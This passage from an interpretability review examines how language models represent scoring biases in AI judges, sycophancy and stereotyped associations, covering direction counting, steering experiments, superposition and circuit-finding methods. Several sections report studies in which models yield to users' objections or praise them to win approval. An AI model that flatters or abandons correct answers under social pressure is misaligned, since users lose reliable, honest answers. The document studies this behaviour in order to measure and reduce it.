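Because the score is linear, removing the main direction necessarily closes the average gap. But expert praise still raises the score by 3 and customer praise now lowers it by 3, so anyone who looked only at the average over a mixture of notes would conclude that the bias had gone. The repeated-projection test from the previous section wouldn't detect it either, because on the remaining axis answers with a note sit at 1 and −1 and answers without one sit at 0, and a linear classifier can't rank the first group above the second better than chance.

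In the example, the first axis accounts for 90% of the squared length of the shifts, yet the second axis changes the score by just as much. Standard PCA subtracts the average shift before measuring variance, so the first axis then accounts for none of the variance and the second for all of it. A share of "variance explained" can therefore leave out the direction that a mean difference would find.

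### Variance and influence

*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) compared how much activations vary along a direction with how much that direction affects predictions in six language models. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two directions account for 90% of the variance, and the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the variance is spread across, is 1.4. Removing the variation along both directions barely harmed the model's predictions. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 29.3 to 269.

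Quemy then pushed activations the same distance along different directions and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved. The average change was 6.0 for the eight directions chosen for their effect on the output, 0.56 for eight random directions and 0.12 for the eight along which activations varied most. About five coordinates were enough to estimate the model's uncertainty about the next token, but recovering the probabilities themselves required hundreds.

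These results come from ordinary text, where most of the variation is unrelated to any particular bias. Subtracting the activations for matched inputs with and without a biasing cue removes much of that variation. The variance along a direction in these differences may therefore be a better guide to its influence, but each direction still has to be tested separately.

The number of directions found also depends on the prompts. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports the participation ratio of the subspace that separates the items a model has to tell apart. The ratio averaged 3.97 across ten instruction-tuned models on a constrained set of prompts, but reached 23.4 in one of them, Mixtral 8×7B, on open-ended prompts. The paper attributes the count to how many items the model has to distinguish in the prompts, not to the model's capacity. If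 so, a bias tested with varied cues could appear to occupy more directions than the same bias tested with one fixed sentence.

### Seven biases in judge models

Xu and colleagues counted directions for several scoring biases. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks and edited the answers in seven ways, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version. The edits changed the answer's stated source ("GPT-4" or "GPT-2"), its length, the reported opinion of earlier reviewers, its citations, its tone, a claim about whether anyone had revised it, or the stated identity of its author.

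Seven judge models then scored the answers. Unfavourable edits lowered every judge's average score, by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and by up to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Favourable edits had little effect on average, though a claim of careful revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's mean score from 5.84 to 6.61.

The researchers examined activations in the three mid-sized open-weight judges, but their count covers only Llama. For the count, they used activations at the final token in layer 25 of 32, and only pairs in which the edit moved the score by at least two points in the expected direction. The table gives the percentage of variance explained.

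| Edit | 1 direction | 3 directions | 5 directions | 10 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disapproved | 47.3 | 78.6 | 89.1 | 95.4 |
| Author has a disliked identity | 43.8 | 75.2 | 86.7 | 94.1 |
| Citations missing | 41.5 | 73.4 | 85.9 | 93.5 |
| Answer carefully revised | 44.2 | 76.0 | 87.4 | 94.3 |
| Emotional tone | 38.7 | 70.8 | 83.5 | 92.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that each bias occupies three to five dimensions, but this depends on the measure. The figures for reviewers' disapproval imply a participation ratio of about 3.5, while explaining 90% of the variance takes six directions.

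They also subtracted the average shift first, so their count describes how the shifts differ from one another. This probably did not remove the average direction, because the leading component had a cosine of 0.94 with the average shift. The shifts differ most in how far they go along their shared direction. Including the average would increase the first direction's share, perhaps considerably, and make each bias look closer to one-dimensional than the table suggests.

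The same figures for a harmless edit, such as a note giving the date, would be a useful comparison. If a harmless note also produced shifts with three to five main directions, the number would reflect how Llama represents appended notes in general.

### Steering along one direction and swapping it for another

Every steering experiment used one direction per bias. Xu and colleagues measured the effect with the Wasserstein distance, which here is roughly how many points the distribution of scores moved. They also tried random directions of the same length and, for each of four biases, the directions for the other three.

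| Edit | Own direction | Another bias's direction (average) | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disapproved | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author has a disliked identity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Citations missing | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Answer not revised | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The tenfold gap mentioned in the first section comes from the paper's summary. In the detailed results, which include two further edits, the ratio ranges from about 6 to 11 and exceeds ten only for reviewers' disapproval. The gap is still far too large to be explained by the size of the disturbance alone.

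Adding the disapproval note to the text moved the scores by 1.66 points, about half as far as steering did. Steering moved them further because the researchers chose its strength to maximise the effect, subject to limits on invalid scores and on changes to the ranking of answers. The experiment therefore shows how far the direction can move the scores under strong steering, which may be further than it moves them when the judge reads an actual note.

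Subtracting the vector from biased answers closed 52% to 62% of the gap to the original scores, or 45% to 54% for answers not used to find the vector. Around half of the bias therefore remained. The rest might lie along the other two to four directions, but subtracting a fixed vector would also leave some bias if every answer had moved along the same line by a different distance. Removing the component along the first direction, and then along the first three or five, would show which explanation is right.

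The swaps are better evidence that more than one direction matters, although they concern differences between biases and not the dimensions of any one bias. In all four cases, the bias's own direction beat the average of its replacements. If each direction worked only because it overlapped with a common "lower the score" direction, the one with the smallest overlap would have done worse than its replacements, even on its own bias. The replacements also beat random directions by a factor of about three to four and a half, so the biases seem to have something in common as well. The comparison for missing citations is unreliable because its 1.62 comes from a classifier's direction at layer 30, whereas the swaps used principal components at layer 31. The best principal component for citations moved scores by only 0.84.

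All of this stays within the researchers' own claim of a sufficient handle on the score, which need not be the judge's only pathway.

### Predicting unfair scores

The same directions can help predict which answers a judge will mark down unfairly. Xu and colleagues projected each layer's activation onto two bias directions and trained a logistic regression on these projections to predict whether the score would fall by at least one point. They trained it on six benchmarks, and it reached an AUC of 0.82 on the other three, which cover social reasoning, social bias and graduate-level science. GPT-4o-mini, which estimated the same risk from the text of the answers, had an AUC of 0.63 on the full test set and slightly less on the three new benchmarks.

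The comparison gives the activations an advantage, because the logistic regression was trained on this judge's past scores while GPT-4o-mini was given no examples. The new benchmarks also contained the same seven kinds of edit, so the test covers new questions but not new biases. Within those limits the result is robust, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.83 when different sets of three benchmarks were held out. A more flexible model with more features did better on familiar benchmarks (0.90) but worse on new ones (0.75), which suggests that the bias directions capture the part of the signal that generalises.

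None of this shows how many directions the judge uses. The predictor combines two directions at each of up to 32 layers, but it could predict just as well if the judge used only one of them, or if the directions were correlated with the unfair score without causing it.

### Three modes of sycophancy

The swaps suggest that different biases overlap in some dimensions and differ in others. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, report a similar pattern within sycophancy. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a respected doctor praising a patient who privately doubts her treatment. They used system prompts to make the model play someone who agrees out of warmth, someone who agrees to win approval, someone who agrees to avoid conflict, or a balanced person who speaks honestly.

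The raw activations depended mostly on the situation, with a cosine of about 0.99 between two personas facing the same one. Jain and colleagues therefore subtracted the balanced persona's activation and analysed the difference. At layer 18, they summarised each of the three modes (warmth, approval-seeking and conflict avoidance) by a 50-dimensional subspace and computed the principal angles between the subspaces. The leading dimensions were almost parallel in all three modes and accounted for about 40% of the variance. They call this the shared sycophancy axis. The modes diverged in dimensions with less variance. Warmth and conflict avoidance shared 17 dimensions with a cosine above 0.9, warmth and approval-seeking shared 13, and approval-seeking and conflict avoidance shared 8.

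Two random subspaces of this size would almost certainly not overlap, so the overlap is real, but what it represents is less clear. The three sycophantic personas were all described as putting social comfort first, so the axis may encode that description as much as any tendency to agree. A linear classifier also separated the modes perfectly, but it may have relied on the persona text, which was always the same for each mode.

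To address this, the researchers wrote 80 new scenarios without personas, and a new classifier separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each mode had its own type of scenario, such as a hostile counterpart for conflict avoidance and a vulnerable one for warmth, so the classifier could have detected the scenario type instead. The mode directions in the two datasets had cosine similarities of only 0.08 to 0.12. A classifier trained on the personas partly carried over to the new scenarios after a correction for the overall difference between the datasets. Its accuracy was 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the text of the scenarios.

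They also tested whether the directions affected the model's behaviour. They took the part of each mode's shift that lies along its top eight directions and added it to the balanced persona's activations. On average, this recovered 98% of the change in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Only the approval-seeking figure is reliable, because its standard deviation was 34 percentage points, compared with about 230 for the other two.

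For approval-seeking, the recovered share rose from 36% with one direction to 92% with four. This rise is compatible with a model that responds to only one direction rather than several, because the researchers added a single vector each time, the mode's average shift projected onto the chosen directions. Allowing more directions brought that vector closer to the full average shift. The result shows that the first principal component is a poor substitute for the average shift.

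Removing the directions had little effect. Let $D$ be the change in the next-token probabilities that an edit causes. The researchers calculated

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{D_{\text{directions}} - D_{\text{random}}}{D_{\text{layer}} - D_{\text{random}}},$$

where the three terms refer to removing the mode's directions, removing the same number of random directions and setting the whole layer's output to zero. Even with 32 directions, necessity stayed below 0.07 for every mode. Jain and colleagues infer that the model stores sycophancy redundantly. That may be right, but deleting a whole layer destroys far more than sycophancy, so a score of 0.07 does not mean that 93% of the sycophancy remained. They also removed the directions only at the last token. Later layers could still read the persona's description from the earlier ones.

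### Directions and attention heads

Genadi and colleagues singled out a small subset of attention heads, which may seem to conflict with a subspace spread over the residual stream. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, that their models abandoned after the user objected.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.7 | 51.7 |
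| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random directions, attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Random directions, MLP | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Probe directions, attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Probe directions, MLP | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe directions, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Steering the heads worked best in both models. In Llama, steering along random directions also reduced the rate by 7 to 9 points, so about a third of the apparent improvement at the heads could come simply from disturbing the model. In Gemma, the improvement is small. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, which would mean 35 reversals out of 86 before steering and 31 out of 90 after.

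Steering along residual-stream probes hardly changed the rate of sycophancy, even though the residual stream contained information about it. A probe at layer 15 of Gemma predicted sycophancy from the residual stream with 99.6% accuracy.

The heads' advantage can't come from a kind of change that is impossible in the residual stream, because everything a head does reaches the rest of the model through that stream. If $w_i$ is the direction for head $i$, $\alpha_i$ the steering strength and $O_i$ the matrix that carries the head's output into the stream, then steering several heads in one layer adds

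$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,O_i\,w_i,$$

ignoring any rescaling. This is one vector. Steering the heads therefore differs from steering the stream in which vector it adds and at how many layers. The probes on individual heads evidently led to better vectors than the probe on the whole stream. A likely reason is that the stream contains many signals that accompany sycophancy without causing it, and a probe will use whichever of them predict best.

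A few heads and a subspace can describe the same mechanism at two levels, as in the first section's example of four heads. A mechanism can also be concentrated in a few heads but not in a few directions, or the reverse, because many heads can write the same vector and one head can write different vectors on different inputs. Jain and colleagues found that approval-seeking had the most compact set of directions of the three modes, but none of the 96 heads they tested was specific to it. Warmth had a less compact set of directions, but 26 heads mattered at least one and a half times as much for it as for the other modes.

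Jain and colleagues regard sycophancy as widely distributed, because removing ten of the most important heads together produced only 1.6% to 4.4% of the disruption caused by deleting a whole layer. Genadi and colleagues instead describe it as localised in a sparse set of heads. The two teams used different models and different kinds of sycophancy, and Genadi and colleagues steered heads rather than removing them. Removal could also have a smaller effect than steering if backup components compensate for the missing heads. A direct test would use one model and one set of prompts, remove the influential heads and measure how far the activations still move along the shared axis. The movement would stop if those heads alone produce it and continue if other components also contribute.

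### Whether the model uses the directions

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise of the user. In Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions were almost identical in the early layers (cosine about 0.99) but nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. The researchers point out that these angles do not show that the model uses the directions independently, so they steered along each direction and measured all three behaviours.

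Each intervention mainly changed the behaviour it targeted. For praise, this is good evidence of independence from sycophantic agreement, because the unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim and such agreement therefore had room to rise. A general "please the user" direction could have raised it, but the praise direction did not.

The main experiment is less informative about the two kinds of agreement than it looks, because a single agreement direction would give the same results. The researchers kept only questions that the model could answer, so it began by accepting every true claim and almost no false ones. They then increased sycophantic agreement and decreased genuine agreement. Increasing a single agreement direction would raise only the acceptance of false claims, since the model already accepted every true one, and decreasing it would mainly lower the acceptance of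 true claims, since the model accepted almost no false ones. Stronger evidence is that the effects persisted after the researchers removed the overlap with the other directions, and that they found the same separation on a harder benchmark that included questions the model might not be able to answer.

How many directions a model uses also depends on the layer and the output. In the final layer of a reward model, a bias may occupy five dimensions, but the linear reward depends only on the direction of the weights $w$. In earlier layers, two directions can have different effects, because later components may respond to them differently.

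To show that a second direction contributes to a bias, researchers would first remove its overlap with the main direction. They would then delete the main direction, measure the bias that remains on new answers, and check whether also deleting the second direction reduces it more than also deleting a random one. They would also look at individual types of cue as well as the average, or they could miss a remainder like the one in the two-dimensional example. Finally, they would add the second direction alone, shifting activations along it no further than a real cue does. Xu and colleagues ran their steering tests only along the main direction of each bias, so their other two to four directions describe how activations vary but have not been tested as causes of the bias. Jain and colleagues did remove many directions at once, but they measured the change in next-token probabilities, not whether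 the model still agreed with the user.

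## How training data arranges features relative to one another

When two directions in a model point partly the same way, activity along one also registers along the other. This overlap makes directions harder to count and could produce a bias. A model might have one accurate feature for nurses and another for women, yet favour "she" for a nurse of unknown gender because their directions overlap. Checking each feature separately would not reveal this bias.

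### Interference between two features

Suppose two features have unit directions $u$ and $v$ with a cosine of 0.3 between them. If only the first is active, at strength 5, the activation is $5u$. A component that reads the second feature by taking a dot product then gets

$$v \cdot 5u = 5 \times 0.3 = 1.5 .$$

The second feature seems to be present at strength 1.5, although nothing in the input corresponds to it. Researchers call this *interference*. The arithmetic applies to any two directions that are not perpendicular, whether or not neurons have single meanings.

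A threshold can sometimes remove interference. Suppose a neuron reads the second feature, subtracts 2 and replaces any negative result with zero. In the table, a third feature also has a cosine of 0.3 with the second and is perpendicular to the first.

| Active features | Reading along $v$ | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First at 5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| First at 8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| First at 5, third at 5 | 3 | 1 |
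| Second at 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Second at 3, first at 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The threshold works in the first row but lets some of the false signal through in the next two. Two interfering features can give the same output as the real one. In the last row the second feature is present, and interference more than doubles the neuron's output. A negative cosine is easier to deal with, because a reading of −1.5 becomes zero without subtraction if the second feature is absent.

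The last linear step, which produces a reward or logits, has no threshold, so interference there directly affects the output.

### The 2022 account: overlap as noise

The standard account of interference comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. Each feature $i$ has a learned vector $W_i$. To recover the features, the network takes the dot product of the compressed activation with each vector, adds a constant $b_i$ and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If one feature is active at strength 1 and all features matter equally, the errors add up to

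$$\sum_i \big(1 - \text{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2 .$$

The first sum is small when the network recovers each active feature accurately. The second is the loss due to interference. Negative overlap adds nothing to it, and a slightly negative $b_j$ can cancel a small positive overlap. Training therefore tends to spread the features out.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of about 0.31 and non-neighbouring directions about −0.81,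 so only neighbours cause interference that the network has to cancel.

This solution depends on features rarely being active together. When Elhage and colleagues tested features that always occurred together, training placed them at right angles if there was room and side by side if there was not. With still less room, it merged them into a single direction. The 2022 paper therefore already contained an exception to the idea that overlap is noise, but it tested only simple artificial correlations.

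### Overlap that helps

Words in real text have a much richer pattern of correlations. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a similar network on about 1.6 million passages from Wikipedia, each made up of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They excluded words such as "the" and represented each passage as a list of 10,000 ones and zeros, showing which of the 10,000 most frequent remaining words it contained. The network's task was to compress this list into far fewer dimensions, 200 in one case, and then reconstruct it. Since each word is a known feature, they could measure exactly how the features overlapped.

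The network's estimate for word $i$ is

$$\hat{f}_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big),$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise. The sum is the interference from other words. In the 2022 account, a good network keeps it close to zero. But if words $i$ and $j$ usually appear together, a positive overlap between them raises the estimate for each word when it should be high.

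Two words that always appear together show why this is efficient. A network can give both the same one-dimensional vector, of length 0.71. Each word then contributes 0.5 to its own estimate and 0.5 to the other's, so both estimates are correct. The squared lengths of the vectors add up to 1, whereas recovering the words separately with perpendicular vectors would need a total of 2. If only one word appears, however, the network gives both an estimate of 0.5, because it has in effect learned to infer each word from the other.

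Developers often train networks with *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. Prieto and colleagues show that recovering $d$ words separately takes a total squared length of about $d$, while a solution that relies entirely on correlations needs only $m$, the number of dimensions. Weight decay therefore favours overlap between correlated words. In their experiments, words with related meanings formed clear clusters when the network had 200 dimensions and weaker ones when it had 800. Adding weight decay restored the clear clusters.

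The names of the months formed a circle in calendar order because each month appears most often with its neighbours. No two months were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder with no threshold could recover them with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. "Christmas" lay near "December", and when "December" was present, it raised the network's estimate for "Christmas". When all twelve months were present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled out.

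The clearest measurement of helpful interference concerns the word "Beatles". The network could hardly reconstruct the word when it was the only one in the input. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the estimate was better than for the word alone, because related words added to it. When those related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative constant and the ReLU usually kept the estimate down, which is the filtering described in 2022.

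Most words still needed filtering by a nonlinear decoder. In a network with 800 dimensions, 4,073 words could be recovered only this way, while the 522 most frequent words met the researchers' criterion for linear recovery. The arrangement of the words was also a poor guide to how well the network represented each one, because even words with an $R^2$ below 0.3 fell into sensible clusters. Two features may lie close together because the network has learned which other features they occur with, before it has learned to tell them apart.

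A network that rebuilds lists of words is far simpler than a language model. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they trained it to report which words had appeared so far, which is close to rebuilding a list. These experiments show that correlations can produce such arrangements, but not how much of a large model's geometry correlations explain.

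### Circles from symmetries in language

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle of months mathematically. They start with word embeddings, which are vectors that a simple model learns from how often pairs of words appear near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, the dot products of the embeddings approximate

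$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}.$$

For months, this quantity depends almost entirely on how far apart $i$ and $j$ are in the year. January is related to March much as June is to August. Each row of the 12-by-12 table is therefore the row above it shifted by one place, and the main patterns of variation in any such table are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves gives month $t$ the coordinates

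$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{12}\right),$$

which trace a circle. Faster waves have smaller amplitudes and add ripples. The same method predicts an open curve for historical years, which do not repeat. The predicted shapes closely matched those in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in a large language model, although the proofs apply only to embeddings.

Karkada and colleagues also deleted the statistics for every pair of months, so the embeddings had no direct information about which months appear together. With 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and each month's relationship to them was enough to place it. Adding a few strongly seasonal words restored the order, but adding number words did not.

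Karkada and colleagues cite a similar result by Chiang and colleagues, who found that embeddings could still complete the analogy between "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" after the removal of every sentence that contained a relevant pair, such as "king" and "queen". Filtering out training sentences that mention both nurses and women might therefore leave the association largely intact, since many other words are linked to both.

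Circular representations can form without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, so that the total starts again at zero after 112. Its representations of the numbers formed circles even though no two numbers appeared together more often than any others. The network used sines and cosines to do the arithmetic. The researchers also trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another. It developed directions in its representations for the cities' coordinates, and was 93% accurate when they kept only those directions and 22% accurate when they removed them. The shape of a representation alone therefore doesn't show whether it reflects patterns in the data or what the task requires.

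### Curved representations

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) investigated a curve in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku and also established what the model used it for. Their paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, examines how the model predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not an image of the page, so it has to keep track of how many characters have appeared since the last break.

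A linear probe could predict the character count from the residual stream with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the model did not store the count along a single direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions were needed to capture 95% of their variance. Nearby counts had similar activations, counts further apart had negative cosine similarities, and counts further apart still had positive ones again. This rebound is a form of interference that results from fitting a long curve into a few dimensions.

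The model stores the count along a curve. A straight line would need very large activations at one end to keep 150 values far enough apart, and giving each value its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The curve also makes it easy to compare two quantities. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for line width, at a slight offset. They then attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

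Interventions confirmed that the model uses this curve. Deleting the subspace greatly increased the prediction error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. Replacing the activation's position in those six dimensions with the average for a different count could change whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues also had a dictionary of ten million features, ten of which responded to the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. These labels are accurate, and together the ten features reconstruct the curve well. But a list of ten detectors obscures that they all mark positions along one quantity, and it makes the rotation look like many separate connections between features. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra complication a "complexity tax". The features still led the researchers to the curve.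 To plot it, they also had to know which quantity to average over, which would be harder for a bias that nobody has identified.

Explaining a bias by directions can also mislead when the model represents a quantity along a curve. Six principal components might look like six separate causes when they describe one quantity, and a single direction might capture only part of that quantity. For example, if the months formed a perfect circle, deleting the direction from January to July would make February identical to June but leave April and October as far apart as before. Length in a reward model could also lie on a curve, in which case the difference between long and short answers would give only a straight line between two regions of it. This is speculation, because Fein and colleagues did not test their length representations for curvature.

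A tidy shape in a model's activations does not guarantee that the shape alone controls behaviour. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with gaps of up to 95 months. The model answered 36.3% correctly. They then fine-tuned it only to make certain circular patterns in its activations more regular, without training it on the correct answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary fine-tuning.

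The neater circles explained little of the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied them into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%, and copying a random subspace of the same size had just as little effect. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions that fine-tuning had changed most, so training on the geometry had also altered something that mattered more.

### Which overlaps affect behaviour

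Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) provide the most direct evidence that overlaps between concepts can affect a language model's answers, in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. They built 32 directions from pairs of opposites, such as soft and hard or beautiful and ugly, in Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, and compared them with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on the same scales. If people tended to rate beautiful things as soft, the models' directions for beauty and softness also tended to have a positive cosine.

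Kozlowski and Boutyline steered a model's representation of a word, such as "piano", along one direction and asked the model to rate the word on another scale. Making a word more "beautiful" could also make the model more likely to call it soft, and the size of such side effects varied with the cosine between the two directions. Both the side effects and the intended effects were much weaker in the larger model. Kozlowski and Boutyline suggest that undesirable behaviour might generalise between aligned features in a similar way. As with other steering experiments, the size of the effect on ordinary answers is unknown.

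Overlap may be most harmful when a combination is unusual. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the cosines between concepts separately to predict which combinations a model would get wrong. They tested small transformers trained on artificial commands, such as "jump twice", and then language models that answered questions requiring two facts or recalled facts in different languages. In each setting, models made more errors when the concepts' directions were close. This is a correlation, so other differences between easy and hard combinations might contribute, but it fits the "Beatles" example, where overlap helped in familiar contexts and the network could barely represent the word without such contexts.

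Many overlaps have almost no effect on the output. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic note, August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They calculated how strongly each token, position and extracted feature directly affects each feature, attention pattern and output logit through the residual stream, which gave about 331 million *virtual weights*. The residual stream has only 256 dimensions, so training cannot set all these weights independently, and some are by-products of overlap.

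In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the correct continuation after the token "IN" is "E", but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. *Effectiveness* is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities. *Helpfulness*, a measure from the earlier work on toy networks by Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, is how much the prediction error rises when one removes the weight. Weights that are ineffective or harmful count as interference. For a weight $w$ that acts directly on the logit of token $j$, effectiveness is

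$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the strength of the source and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to the token. A large weight therefore has little effect if its source is rarely active or if the token is almost never a plausible continuation.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.38. The size of a weight was a much worse guide to whether it could be removed, so a large overlap is, on its own, weak evidence of an effect on behaviour. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, and within each type of connection the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. These figures come from a tiny model trained without weight decay, so they may not carry over to larger models and do not test the prediction that weight decay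 encourages helpful overlap.

### An association between a profession and a gender

An overlap between feature directions could bias a model's choice of pronoun. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "nurse" is active at strength 5 and its direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction for "female", giving "female" an activation of 1.5. If the output layer adds this amount to the logit for "she", and "she" and "he" would otherwise be equally likely, the probability of "she" becomes $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 82%. This bias requires no separate feature for the stereotype. Deleting the "nurse" feature would remove the bias, but it would also remove the profession. A more precise edit would subtract the component of the "nurse" direction that lies along "female".

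Good evidence supports parts of this account. Kozlowski and Boutyline cite earlier studies of word embeddings in which the cosines between directions reflected gender bias. Prieto and colleagues show how correlations in text can produce overlap, and Kozlowski and Boutyline's steering experiment shows that overlap can change a language model's answers. But the complete explanation is still an inference, because none of these studies measured the angle between a profession and a gender inside a large language model, changed it and checked the model's choice of pronouns.

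The results on interference weights also suggest that such an overlap could matter more than most. "She" is often a plausible next word, and at a probability of 0.5 the factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is 0.25, about 250 times its value for a token with a probability of 0.001. If most nurses in the training text are women, favouring "she" improves the model's predictions of that text, so the overlap might count as helpful by Turner and colleagues' definition. Removing the harmful weights would then leave the bias in place.

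A model could also favour "she" after "nurse" even if its directions for "nurse" and "female" are perpendicular. A neuron in a later layer might detect the nurse feature and raise the logit for "she" directly. To distinguish this from a bias caused by overlapping directions, researchers could remove the overlap at one layer and check that the model still recognises the profession. If the preference for "she" disappeared, it depended on the overlap. If it remained, they would need to find the components that link the profession to the pronoun.

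## Explaining a bias by a small circuit

To find the components that link a profession to a pronoun, researchers have to trace a circuit that carries information about the profession through the model. Two recent studies of social bias use edge attribution patching to look for such circuits. This method scores every connection in a model at once.

### From components to connections

Vig and colleagues began this line of work with *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a study of gender bias in GPT-2. They used activation patching, replacing the output of one attention head at a time with that head's output on a counterfactual prompt. Chintam and colleagues later used this procedure as a baseline in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023).

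For prompts about professions, they measured bias as the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by the probability of the stereotypical one. If swapping a head's output raises this ratio from 0.25 to 0.5, a 100% increase, the head has an *indirect effect* of 1. The heads with the largest effects were in the middle layers of each version of GPT-2. In GPT-2 Medium, one of these heads attended directly from "she" or "he" to the person stereotypically linked to that pronoun.

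Testing a whole head doesn't show where its output goes. Every later component can read what a head adds to the residual stream, so a head might pass a stereotype to one MLP and grammatical information to another. An *edge* connects one component's output to one later component, so testing edges can separate these cases. GPT-2 Small has 158 nodes (144 heads, 12 MLPs, the input and the output) joined by 32,491 edges. Each head has three inputs with separate edges. Two determine where the head attends, and the third determines what it copies.

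### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced the method in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). The method starts with a clean prompt, such as "Afghan people are so", and a corrupted prompt of the same length in tokens but with a different attribute of interest. Researchers also choose a number $L$ that measures the bias in the output, such as the probability of positive next words minus that of negative ones.

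Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to a later component $v$ contains the output of each earlier component $u$ as a separate term. Patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ replaces that term in $v$'s input with its value from the corrupted run, while all other components still receive the clean value. The resulting change in $L$ is the edge's effect. Measuring every edge's effect exactly takes one run per edge, which is more than 32,000 runs for each pair of prompts in GPT-2 Small.

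Edge attribution patching estimates the effect from a slope instead:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \left|\left(a_u^{\text{corrupted}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}\right)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}\right|.$$

Here $a_u$ is the output of $u$ and $z_v$ is the input to $v$. Two forward passes give the activations and one backward pass gives the slopes for all edges. If the output of $u$ changes by (0.2, −0.1) and the slope at $v$ is (3, 4), the score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

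Researchers then sort the edges by score and keep the top $k$ as the candidate circuit. The score has no sign, so the list mixes edges that strengthen the bias with edges that weaken it, as the neuron rankings in *Fairness Pruning* did. The estimate also assumes that $L$ changes linearly, so a common variant, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, much as SHIFT did when scoring features instead of components.

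The method fails altogether for some choices of $L$. One example is the KL divergence, which researchers often use to measure how far an intervention moves a model's output probabilities. It is never negative and equals zero for the unaltered model, so it has a minimum there. Its gradient at that point is therefore zero, and every edge gets a score of zero.

The ranking still needs a test. Researchers keep the top $k$ edges, ablate the rest and compare the bias score with that of the whole model:

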